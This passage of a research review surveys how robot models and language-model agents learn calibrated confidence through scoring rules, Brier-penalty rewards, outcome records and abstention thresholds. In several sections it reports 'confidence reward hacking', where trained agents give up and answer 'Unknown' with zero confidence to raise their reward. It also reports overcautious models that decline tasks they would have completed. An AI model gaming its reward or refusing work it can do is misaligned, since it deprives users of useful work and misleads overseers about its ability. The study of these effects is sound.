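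confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇) / 7

The model learns these probabilities by imitating demonstrations, so they measure its confidence in its next movement. They may still help predict whether the robot will complete the task, because a robot tends to be both more confident and more successful in familiar situations.

The researchers tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with 500 attempts for each group of tasks. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on groups where they succeeded more often. The other two models showed no clear pattern. Higher success rates alone explained only part of the relationship.

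OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a task, and then levelled off or got worse. By then, the robot had seen more of the scene. Towards the end, its confidence could stay high even when it had already failed. For example, a robot that has knocked over a bottle may assign high confidence to its next arm movement, although it can no longer finish the task.

Calibration also depended on the wording of the instruction. Zollo and Zemel had a language model rephrase each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the robot's confidence over them, which cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. The Brier score improved less. Averaging removes some of the noise in the robot's confidence but gives it no new information about its abilities.

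Many newer robot models generate smooth movements directly and have no such probabilities. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, estimate instead how familiar the robot's situation is. They attach a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment in a set of successful demonstrations, and train a small network to predict the list from the robot model's internal state. If a state occurs only once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the square of each number is 1. If the state occurs n times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, whose expected square is

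E[((c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n)²] = 1/n

A state that occurs 100 times scores about 0.01. Low scores indicate situations from which demonstrators often succeeded. The researchers converted the scores into probabilities by fitting Platt scaling to the robot's own successes and failures. Demonstrations can teach a robot to recognize a promising attempt, but the robot needs its own results to learn how often such attempts succeed. On LIBERO, the method estimated success better than the alternatives, and the robot did better when it handed over to an expert when its confidence was low.

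Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, used outcomes to change the robot model itself. OpenVLA attempted ten longer tasks from 50 starting positions each and succeeded in 243 of the 500 attempts. Godwin paired moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, matched by how much of the attempt had passed. Training then aimed to make confidence at least 0.2 higher in the successful attempt, using the loss

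loss = [max(0, 0.2 − confidence in success + confidence in failure)]²

For example, if the two confidences are 0.70 and 0.65, the loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. The loss falls to zero once the confidences are at least 0.2 apart. Both attempts in a pair are at the same task because the model could otherwise reduce the loss just by learning which tasks are hard.

On 100 attempts that Godwin had kept out of training, AUROC rose from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.74. The loss depends only on the difference between two confidences, so it helps separate successes from failures but doesn't make the confidences match actual success rates. The robot's average success rate fell from 58% to 55%, though it stayed at 58% in one of the three training runs.

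Godwin also tested a simpler method that avoids that risk. It trains a linear probe on the original model's internal states, which leaves the robot's movements unchanged. The probe's AUROC was 0.64, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods ran from −0.01 to 0.20. Changing the robot model may therefore have been no better than reading its internal states.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network on such states to warn of failures before they happen. They collected 3,180 attempts in simulation and on real robots, and used Google's Gemini to label the point in each failed attempt's video where it went wrong. For failed attempts, they trained the network only on the part before the mistake, because later moments would have taught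 it to recognise failures that had already happened.

The researchers chose the alarm threshold to meet two targets at once, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of early warnings. These targets also limit how often an alarm can be wrong. If a share π of attempts fail, at least a share β of failures trigger an early alarm, and at most a share α of successes trigger a false one, then

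P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With invented values of π = 30%, β = 60% and α = 20%, at least 56% of alarms (0.18 / 0.32) would be genuine.

Depending on the targets, the method set no threshold in four to seven of 14 simulated runs because the data did not support one. In the other runs, the method met both targets on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% for two earlier ways of setting the threshold.

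To measure early warnings, Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the share of failures caught in time across false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score at most 20%. In simulation, their network scored 68% on familiar tasks and 39% on tasks that required a skill absent from its training. On the real robot, which had only eight tasks, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on unfamiliar ones, only slightly better than random alarms.

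## Which kinds of feedback produce accurate confidence

Several of the robot systems learned to predict success from attempts that someone had marked as successes or failures. Language model agents can use the same kind of information, but what they learn from it depends on how they receive it.

| Feedback | What the agent receives | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Results within a session | Tool outputs, error messages and test results during a job | What its last action did, and how the current job is going |
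| Pass-or-fail reward | In training, 1 for success and 0 for failure | Which actions succeed more often |
| Reward that scores confidence | In training, a score that depends on both the result and the stated probability | How often it succeeds at different kinds of task |
| Outcome record | A list of past attempts and their results, to read or to train on | How often it succeeded at tasks like those in the list |

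Results within a session don't change the model's weights, so the agent loses what it learned when the session ends unless someone saves it. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) notes that models often struggle to adjust their confidence to such results. In *CaliMem* (2026), a memory system for data agents, the agent writes down the score it expects before each trial, along with its reasons and a result that would count against them. Afterwards it calculates how far off its prediction was and revises its notes. The agent can infer from a bad prediction that something in its notes may be wrong, but not which part.

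### Why a pass-or-fail reward ignores confidence

Suppose a coding agent has probability p of repairing the login service and states a confidence of q. If it receives a reward of 1 for a working repair and 0 for a broken one, its expected reward is p, regardless of q. An agent that says 99% before every repair has the same expected reward as an equally skilled agent that states p, so training on this reward does not directly correct its stated confidence.

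*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* includes a test of this. One small agent in the simulated household ALFWorld earned rewards for completing chores and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for accurate confidence. Its calibration error was 0.42 before training and 0.43 afterwards. (Its success rate did not rise either, so the test doesn't show what happens to confidence as an agent improves.)

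In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. With a pass-or-fail reward, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the model's AUROC was 0.50, and its Brier score was 0.37, the same as the share of questions it got wrong. These figures fit a model that reports almost 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration improved because it got more questions right, without its confidence becoming any more informative.

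A pass-or-fail reward can make a model's confidence less accurate when confidence means the probability the model gives to each option. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses between fixed options, explains why. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%, a model that picks the first with probability x earns an average reward of 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x). This reward is highest when x is 1, so training leads the model to put all its probability on an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. This may help explain why GPT-4's probabilities were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

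### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues kept the reward for a correct answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the best confidence to report, q, is the agent's actual chance of success, p. An agent with a 40% chance of success that reports 90% scores 0.5² = 0.25 points less on average than if it had reported 40%. The agent doesn't have to know p beforehand, because over many attempts the confidence levels that score better become more likely. An honest agent scores p² on average, so it can also raise its score by getting better at the task.

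The same reward follows from the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error when the confidence threshold is t. An agent that states a confidence of q in effect offers to answer every question with a threshold below q and to abstain on the rest. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the points are averaged over all thresholds, with any positive weights, an agent gets the highest expected score by stating its true confidence. With the weight 2(1 − t), the average is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the reward above.

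The table compares the rewards on HotpotQA and on the average of six other question sets. In the last row, a second model learned to predict success from the first model's answers, each marked right or wrong.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
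| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Pass-or-fail reward plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The Brier penalty lowered the model's accuracy by about one point but nearly eliminated its calibration error on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still 0.21, about half of what it had been before training.

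The model trained with the penalty also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of its gain on HotpotQA came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told this model to skip the analysis, its error was still 0.09. Asking the pass-or-fail model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### When a wrong answer pays better

The size of the penalty matters. If the researchers multiply it by λ, an honest agent expects to earn

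p − λp(1 − p)

With λ = 2 this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever the agent's chance of success is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns zero. The agent therefore scores highest by answering this way on every question it is more likely to get wrong than right. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

They looked for it by training a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a similar version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

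| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail reward | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty, λ = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

As the theory predicts, the heavier penalty reduced accuracy most, proportionally, on hard questions. A model trained with this penalty may answer "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Doubling the penalty cut accuracy almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another. Training with only the penalty, and no reward for correctness, left accuracy close to zero on all four datasets.

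### Two rewards for search agents

Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study found that search made a model more confident in its wrong answers, tried two rewards for accurate confidence. The first is the weighted Brier reward, with λ set to 1 or 1/3. The second, which they call the margin-separated calibration reward, uses one weight for right answers and another for wrong ones:

right answer: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]

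wrong answer: −β₂q²

Here are the values each reward gives for a right and a wrong answer at 80% and zero confidence, with both β weights set to 1 for illustration.

| | Right, 80% | Wrong, 80% | Right, 0% | Wrong, 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Brier, λ = 1 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted Brier, λ = 1/3 | 0.99 | −0.21 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Margin-separated | 1.96 | −0.64 | 1 | 0 |

With λ = 1, a right answer given with zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one. Xuan and colleagues designed the margin-separated reward to give every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

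The new reward favours honesty only if its two weights are equal. The expected reward is

p{1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]} − (1 − p)β₂q²

To find the best confidence to state, set the slope with respect to q to zero:

2pβ₁(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)β₂q = 0

q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂)

When β₁ equals β₂, the weights cancel and the best report is p. Otherwise the best report differs from p, except when success is impossible or certain. If β₂ is twice β₁, for example, an agent with a 50% chance of success does best by reporting 33%.

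With equal weights, the margin-separated reward is also closely related to the first one, since it equals (1 + β) times a weighted Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β). For example, β = 1 gives twice the reward for λ = 1/2. Any λ below 1 gives every right answer a higher reward than any wrong one. If the two rewards produce different results in an experiment, the difference could therefore come from the size of the weights, unequal weights or chance, rather than from separation itself.

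The agents searched a stored copy of Wikipedia and trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Natural Questions (NQ) and on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions that played no part in its training:

| | Accuracy, NQ | Calibration error, NQ | AUROC, NQ | Accuracy, SimpleQA | Calibration error, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA |
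|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for confidence | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Weighted Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Weighted Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The agent with λ = 1 had by far the best calibration error and AUROC, but answered only about half as many questions correctly on NQ. Xuan and colleagues see this as reward hacking. An agent that gives up on a question can be sure its answer is wrong, which makes its confidence look accurate, so calibration figures mean little without accuracy figures.

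This collapse is surprising, because with λ = 1 an honest agent never gains by giving up. But agents start out overconfident. An agent that has a 30% chance of success but reports 90% scores 0.3² − 0.6² = −0.27 on average, so it can immediately raise its score to zero by giving up and reporting zero confidence. Learning to report 30% would be better still, but the agent may give up before it learns to do so. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues saw such a collapse with λ = 1, so it probably depends on the details of training.

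The margin-separated reward had similar benefits for two other small models. On NQ, calibration error fell from 0.363 to 0.238 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.452 to 0.272 for Qwen3-4B. AUROC rose from 0.563 to 0.637 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.634 to 0.724 for Qwen3-4B, meaning both became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Both were still badly calibrated by the standards of the HotpotQA experiment above.

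Xuan and colleagues then connected the trained agents to live web search and tested them on SimpleQA again. The agents trained with the margin-separated reward were better calibrated than those trained without a reward for confidence, and the two groups' accuracy was within one percentage point of each other. However, live search made the questions much easier, raising the smallest agent's accuracy from 36.6% to 76.2%. An overconfident agent will look better calibrated when its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same.

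For mathematics, the researchers trained a new agent that could run code. The experiment therefore shows that the reward works with another kind of tool, but it does not show that confidence learned from search carries over. Calibration error fell from 0.692 to 0.573 on the AIME 2024 competition problems, from 0.687 to 0.519 on AIME 2025, and from 0.151 to 0.057 on the easier MATH-500. On AIME 2024, AUROC rose only from 0.489 to 0.548, so the agent's confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

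### Scoring confidence throughout a job

The rewards above score a single confidence estimate at the end of the work. An agent also needs to know early in a long job whether it is likely to succeed. The probabilities it gives to its next actions may not help. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrators who opened and closed the gripper at random when it was empty. The robot is very uncertain about this movement, which has no effect on its success.

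*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains a multi-step agent to state its confidence at every step, and scores each statement against the final result:

reward for confidence = 1 − (confidence − success)²

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B tried each ALFWorld chore six times per training round. Across four versions of the reward, calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed near 20%. Much of the improvement came from the model learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Because failed attempts are longer, only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts.

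AUROC gives better evidence that the agent learned to tell tasks apart. It rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 in the first three steps. Before training, the agent said 50% by default at the first step of every task. Afterwards, it could already recognise some of the chores it would fail. However, it did not get better at telling good attempts at the same chore from bad ones. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did improve this ability in the first few steps.

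The researcher also compared six ways of scoring confidence on recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop. All six gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a score for confidence. One of the six was not a proper scoring rule, and AUROC can't show whether it distorted the probabilities.

Other recent work applies a Brier penalty to agents that search the web over several steps. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies it to forecasts of world events, so its agents learn to predict those events rather than their own success.

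### Learning what actions do without a score

Many jobs have no automatic test of success. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the results of their own actions, without rewards. At each point in a recording of an expert, the agent proposed actions other than the expert's, carried them out and saw what happened. An agent learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and get an error message.

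The researchers used these results to train the model in two ways. In the first, the model learned to predict what would follow each action. In the second, it compared the results of the expert's action with those of its own, explained in writing why the expert's was better, and trained on the explanation. They tested both methods on three models in eight environments, including household chores, online shopping and travel planning. Both methods did better than imitating the expert alone in all 24 combinations of model and environment, by between 0.6 and 18.4 points.

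Training Llama-3.1-8B on its own explanations of the expert's choices improved its success in WebShop only when it had seen what the alternatives led to. Success rose from 47.3% to 58.2% when the explanations were based on actual results, and fell to 25.0% when they were not. The ungrounded explanations described good actions, much as a manual does, and may have included invented facts.

This kind of training addresses the two-box problem Ortega and colleagues described, because the agent opens boxes itself and sometimes finds the frog, so it learns what its actions cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the agents' success but not their confidence, so their results don't show whether the agents also learned how reliable they were.

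### Reading a record of past results

An agent can also learn from an outcome record without any training, by reading it in the prompt. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, had models produce the record by playing a game. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered a question with four options and stated its confidence c. Its score was

right answer: 30 × log₂(4c)

wrong answer: 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

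At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The model again gets the best expected score by reporting its true confidence. The researchers then showed the model the history of the game before each new question, including whether it had been overconfident. They also told it to think step by step. The table gives averages for four models on three sets of questions.

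| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Game history only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The full method cut calibration error by 58%, but most of that reduction came from reasoning, which made the models right more often. The history lowered the error by only about 0.03 to 0.04, and adding it to reasoning slightly lowered AUROC. The models seem to have learned from the history that they were too confident in general, which doesn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

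The scoring formula may have mattered less than the record of right and wrong answers. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that adds c − 1/4 for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. This isn't a proper scoring rule, though they describe it as one. A player with probability p of being right has an expected score of (2p − 1)(c − 1/4), so a player with a 60% chance should claim the highest confidence allowed. Yet calibration error was only 0.011 worse with this rule. The flawed score did little harm because the models were reading about their results rather than training to maximise the score.

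A record with more detail than a success rate can help an agent judge its chances on individual tasks. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, agents read accounts of past attempts at similar tasks before giving their confidence. Replacing those accounts with a single success rate lowered AUROC by 0.044 on simulated phone apps and software repairs, but made little difference on reasoning questions, where similar tasks tended to have similar results. The accounts also had to include verified results, because agents often described failed attempts as successes before they learned the outcome.

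### Whether the agent has to act itself

An outcome record requires attempts, but the system that learns from the record need not be the one that made them. In the study by Damani and colleagues, the second model learned only from a record and had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, close to the 0.03 of the model that learned its confidence while answering. With training on mathematics, the second model had the same calibration error as the model with the Brier penalty (0.10) and a better AUROC on the mathematics tests (0.78 against 0.67). The work on Generalized Correctness Models found that a predictor can even benefit from other models' records.

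The model that learned while answering did better on questions unlike those in its HotpotQA training, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as it improves, and it can use the same internal information to answer and to judge its answers. Their test without the written analysis supports the first reason. On the unfamiliar questions, skipping the analysis raised the model's calibration error from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the second model's 0.24. So at least for calibration, the advantage may have come from reasoning rather than from acting.

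An agent that acts can choose what goes into its record. If a coding agent has always declined to repair databases, its record contains nothing about them, and a system that studies the record can't learn whether the agent could repair one. The students in backpacks could improve their judgments by trying narrower doorways. An agent needs the same freedom to attempt jobs near the limit of its ability, preferably where failure does little harm.

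### When abilities change after the record

An agent's outcome record may no longer be accurate after the agent changes. When the coding agent's developer secretly swapped in a weaker model, the record still showed 80% success, but the true rate was 50%. New results would correct the agent's estimate only slowly. After 100 repairs with the old model and 100 with the new one, the record would show about 130 successes, for an estimate of 65%, still 15 points too high. The agent could use only its last 20 repairs, but chance alone would typically put an estimate from so few off by about 11 points. If the developer marks the date of the change in the record, the agent can give less weight to earlier results.

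A reward for accurate confidence can keep an agent's confidence in line with its changing abilities as long as training continues. As the model trained by Damani and colleagues became more accurate, the reward kept comparing its confidence with its latest answers. Once training stops, a new tool or harness can make the learned confidence wrong again. Live search more than doubled the accuracy of one of Xuan and colleagues' trained agents without changing the model.

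Out-of-date experience can also lead an agent to use a tool wrongly. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models whose earlier experience no longer matched the version of the tool they were using. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded in 46% of runs. Agents given a history of that task written by the researchers succeeded in 88% of runs when the history included a step that read back the stored result, and in 58% when it didn't. The agents copied the procedure they had seen. When the history included the check, 84% read back their first change, compared with 30% after their own earlier task. An agent that keeps checking its results can find out that its experience is out of date before it has failed often enough for its success rate to show the change.

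## Whether agents that know their limits act more cautiously

Whether self-knowledge makes an agent more cautious depends partly on what caution means. An agent can have accurate confidence but ignore it when deciding what to do, or act sensibly on confidence that is too high. Learning its real abilities might also make an agent bolder.

An agent might attempt fewer tasks because it thinks it is less likely to succeed. Its estimate of its chances might also be unchanged, but it now requires a higher chance of success before trying. Or it might refuse only the tasks it would fail. Any of these could explain why a coding agent that used to accept every repair now declines half of them. If it declines repairs it would have completed, it gives up useful work.

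### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose an agent gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, and declining costs nothing. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth on average

pG − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when

p > L / (G + L)

If an agent would gain a dollar by succeeding and lose a dollar by failing, it should act when its chance of success is above 50%. If breaking a login service would do nine times as much harm as repairing it would do good, the agent should attempt the repair only when its chance of success is above 90%.

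The three agents in the earlier ten-task example succeed at the same four tasks but state different confidence. With one dollar at stake each way, the rule gives these results:

| | Confidence on the 4 successes | Confidence on the 6 failures | Tasks accepted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 40% | 0 | $0 |
| Agent B | 90% | 70% | 10 | −$2 |
| Agent C | 90% | 10% | 4 | $4 |

Agent B ranks the tasks perfectly but loses money. It would earn $4 if it lowered every estimate by 25 points, or if it kept its estimates and required an estimate of at least 80% to accept a task. It would make the same choices either way, so we can't tell from the number of refusals whether an agent has become less confident or stricter. Neither change would help Agent A, which can only accept everything or nothing.

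An agent that would succeed at seven of ten tasks but puts its chance at each at 40% declines them all and earns nothing. If it learned that its real chance was 70%, it would accept them all and earn $4, so self-knowledge should make this agent attempt more. The crawling infants who refused slopes they could manage also underestimated themselves. Barkan and colleagues point out that accurate self-knowledge also helps an agent with harmful aims choose actions that will succeed.

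The estimates don't have to be exact. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on decisions that agents face again and again, proves that an error in an estimate does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. Its example comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. When an automatic test fails, either a recent change broke something or the test is unreliable. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours of a developer's time, undoing a harmless change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. If b is the probability of a real fault, ignoring the failure wastes 2b hours on average and undoing the change wastes 1 − b hours. Asking therefore takes the least time on average when b is between 12.5% and 75%. An agent that estimates 30% when the truth is 50% asks a person, as it should. An agent that estimates 80% when the truth is 70%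 undoes the change instead of asking, which wastes about three minutes on average.

### Contracts that cost money to fail

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn to decline tasks they would fail. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told the result. All of this stayed in its prompt for later offers. The researchers instructed the model to maximise its profit and warned it that failing a contract it had accepted meant it had been overconfident.

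Half of the contracts were solvable. The researchers drew the solvable ones from 271 tasks that every model had solved and the unsolvable ones from 193 that every model had failed, with some substitutions for two models released later. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a series of nine, and each model went through all of them. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that could tell the two kinds of task apart perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

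By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than at the first, but their AUROC improved slightly at most. Greater capability did not always help, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models stayed overconfident, predicting success on more than half of the contracts even after repeated failures.

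A model can earn more without getting better at telling tasks apart. If it accepts a share s of the solvable contracts and a share f of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is

(s − f) / 2

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, because both shares are 1. If it then declines the contracts it is least sure of, and so accepts 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the others, it earns 20 cents per offer, even though it may rank the contracts the same way as before. But if its AUROC were 0.5, it would accept both kinds at the same rate and earn nothing, however many it declined. The Sonnet models could profit from declining more because they could already tell solvable contracts from the others to some extent.

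That ability may not have depended on self-knowledge. Every model had solved the same tasks and failed the same tasks, so general knowledge of which tasks are hard for language models would have been enough to choose perfectly.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions followed from their stated chances of success. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and found the stated chance in each group that best separated acceptances from refusals. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. The researchers conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, and did badly because the estimates were too high. Agent B is rational in the same sense, since accepting the task would be a good decision if its chance of success really were 70%.

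The thresholds also suggest how much each model disliked losing. At a threshold of p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × (value of gaining $1) = (1 − p) × (cost of losing $1)

With a threshold of 80%, for example, losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. By this measure all the models were risk-averse, meaning they required better than even odds. A small drop in confidence could therefore greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted.

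However, any steady threshold between 0% and 100% fits some such set of values, so the only evidence that the models were rational is that they kept to a threshold. A high threshold may also have causes other than risk aversion. A model that has learned that its "80%" usually means a 50% chance of success should require more than 80%, as Agent B should. The models also had instructions to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

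### Whether confidence drives refusals

If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, that suggests its confidence affects its decisions, but the two might only be correlated. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) by changing a model's confidence directly. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They added to its activations a pattern associated with high or low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed its confidence down as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they pushed it up. Most of the effect came from a shift in the model's confidence, rather than a change in how much confidence it required to answer.

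The confidence that drove these refusals only weakly predicted whether the model's answers were right. A probe on the same activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. When the model went from answering a third of the questions to answering nearly all of them, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The older GPT-4o also declined many questions for a small gain in accuracy. When the researchers let it abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. It must have declined many questions it would have got right. It behaved as if it needed about 77% confidence to answer, though nobody had set a threshold.

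### When the penalty for an error changes

Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes at a dollar throughout, so they did not test whether a model's threshold rises when errors become more expensive, as it should if the model weighs the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. It abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at an instructed threshold of only about 46%.

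Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used 4,326 short factual questions to try out their proposal to tell models how a test treats errors. In the table, a right answer earns one point, an error loses one and abstaining earns zero. For the last column, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

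| | Not told the penalty | Told the penalty | Told, and answering only if two attempts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models did better when they knew the penalty. They also abstained more when the penalty rose to three points and then nine, for which the rule sets thresholds of 75% and 90%. But at both penalties, without the second attempt, every model scored below zero and would have done better to abstain on everything. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives one reason why stating a penalty may not be enough. The penalty provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its true chance of success.

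In another experiment, the models barely responded to the penalty for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, the models kept answering almost every question. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 51%. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

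The researchers then had a program apply the rule, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. At penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. Most of the loss therefore came from the models ignoring the stakes. Abstaining on every question would have scored zero, so Gemini's remaining loss came from overconfidence.

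The wording of the instructions can affect abstention more than the stakes do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions, using instructions written by Kalai and colleagues. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with this line, and also lowered it slightly without the line. The threshold also had little effect on eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, when the line was present.

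In these models, a high refusal rate therefore didn't show that they were weighing the consequences of errors. Their decisions barely depended on the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right, so ignorance of their own chances can't fully explain this. Two of the larger models did respond to a stated probability, but not when they had to judge their own answers. The models in the contract experiment may similarly have kept to a threshold without being able to adjust it to new stakes.

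### Learning to weigh the costs

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested when eight models would act on their own predictions, such as whether a loan application would succeed, and when they would leave the decision to a person. The researchers gave the models a simple rule for each case and told them how often it was right. They defined a model's threshold as the accuracy at which it would hand half of its decisions to a person. Developers may care less about a model's natural threshold than about whether they can change it.

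Thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.3 70B, which would decline to act on more than half of their decisions even if they were certain to be right. The researchers estimated how accurate each model believed itself to be by removing the accuracy figures and observing how often it acted. Mixtral was very overconfident, behaving as if it were right 97% of the time when the models' real average accuracies were between 75% and 80%, yet it was also very reluctant to act. GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were right 80% of the time, close to its real 78%, but was willing to act at little better than even odds. Across the eight models, the threshold depended little on how accurate a model believed itself to be, so correcting an agent's view of its abilities would not by itself make its threshold suit the job.

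The researchers then told two models that the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for asking a person. If the penalties are 4 and 1, and p is the model's chance of being right, it should ask when 4(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means when p is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
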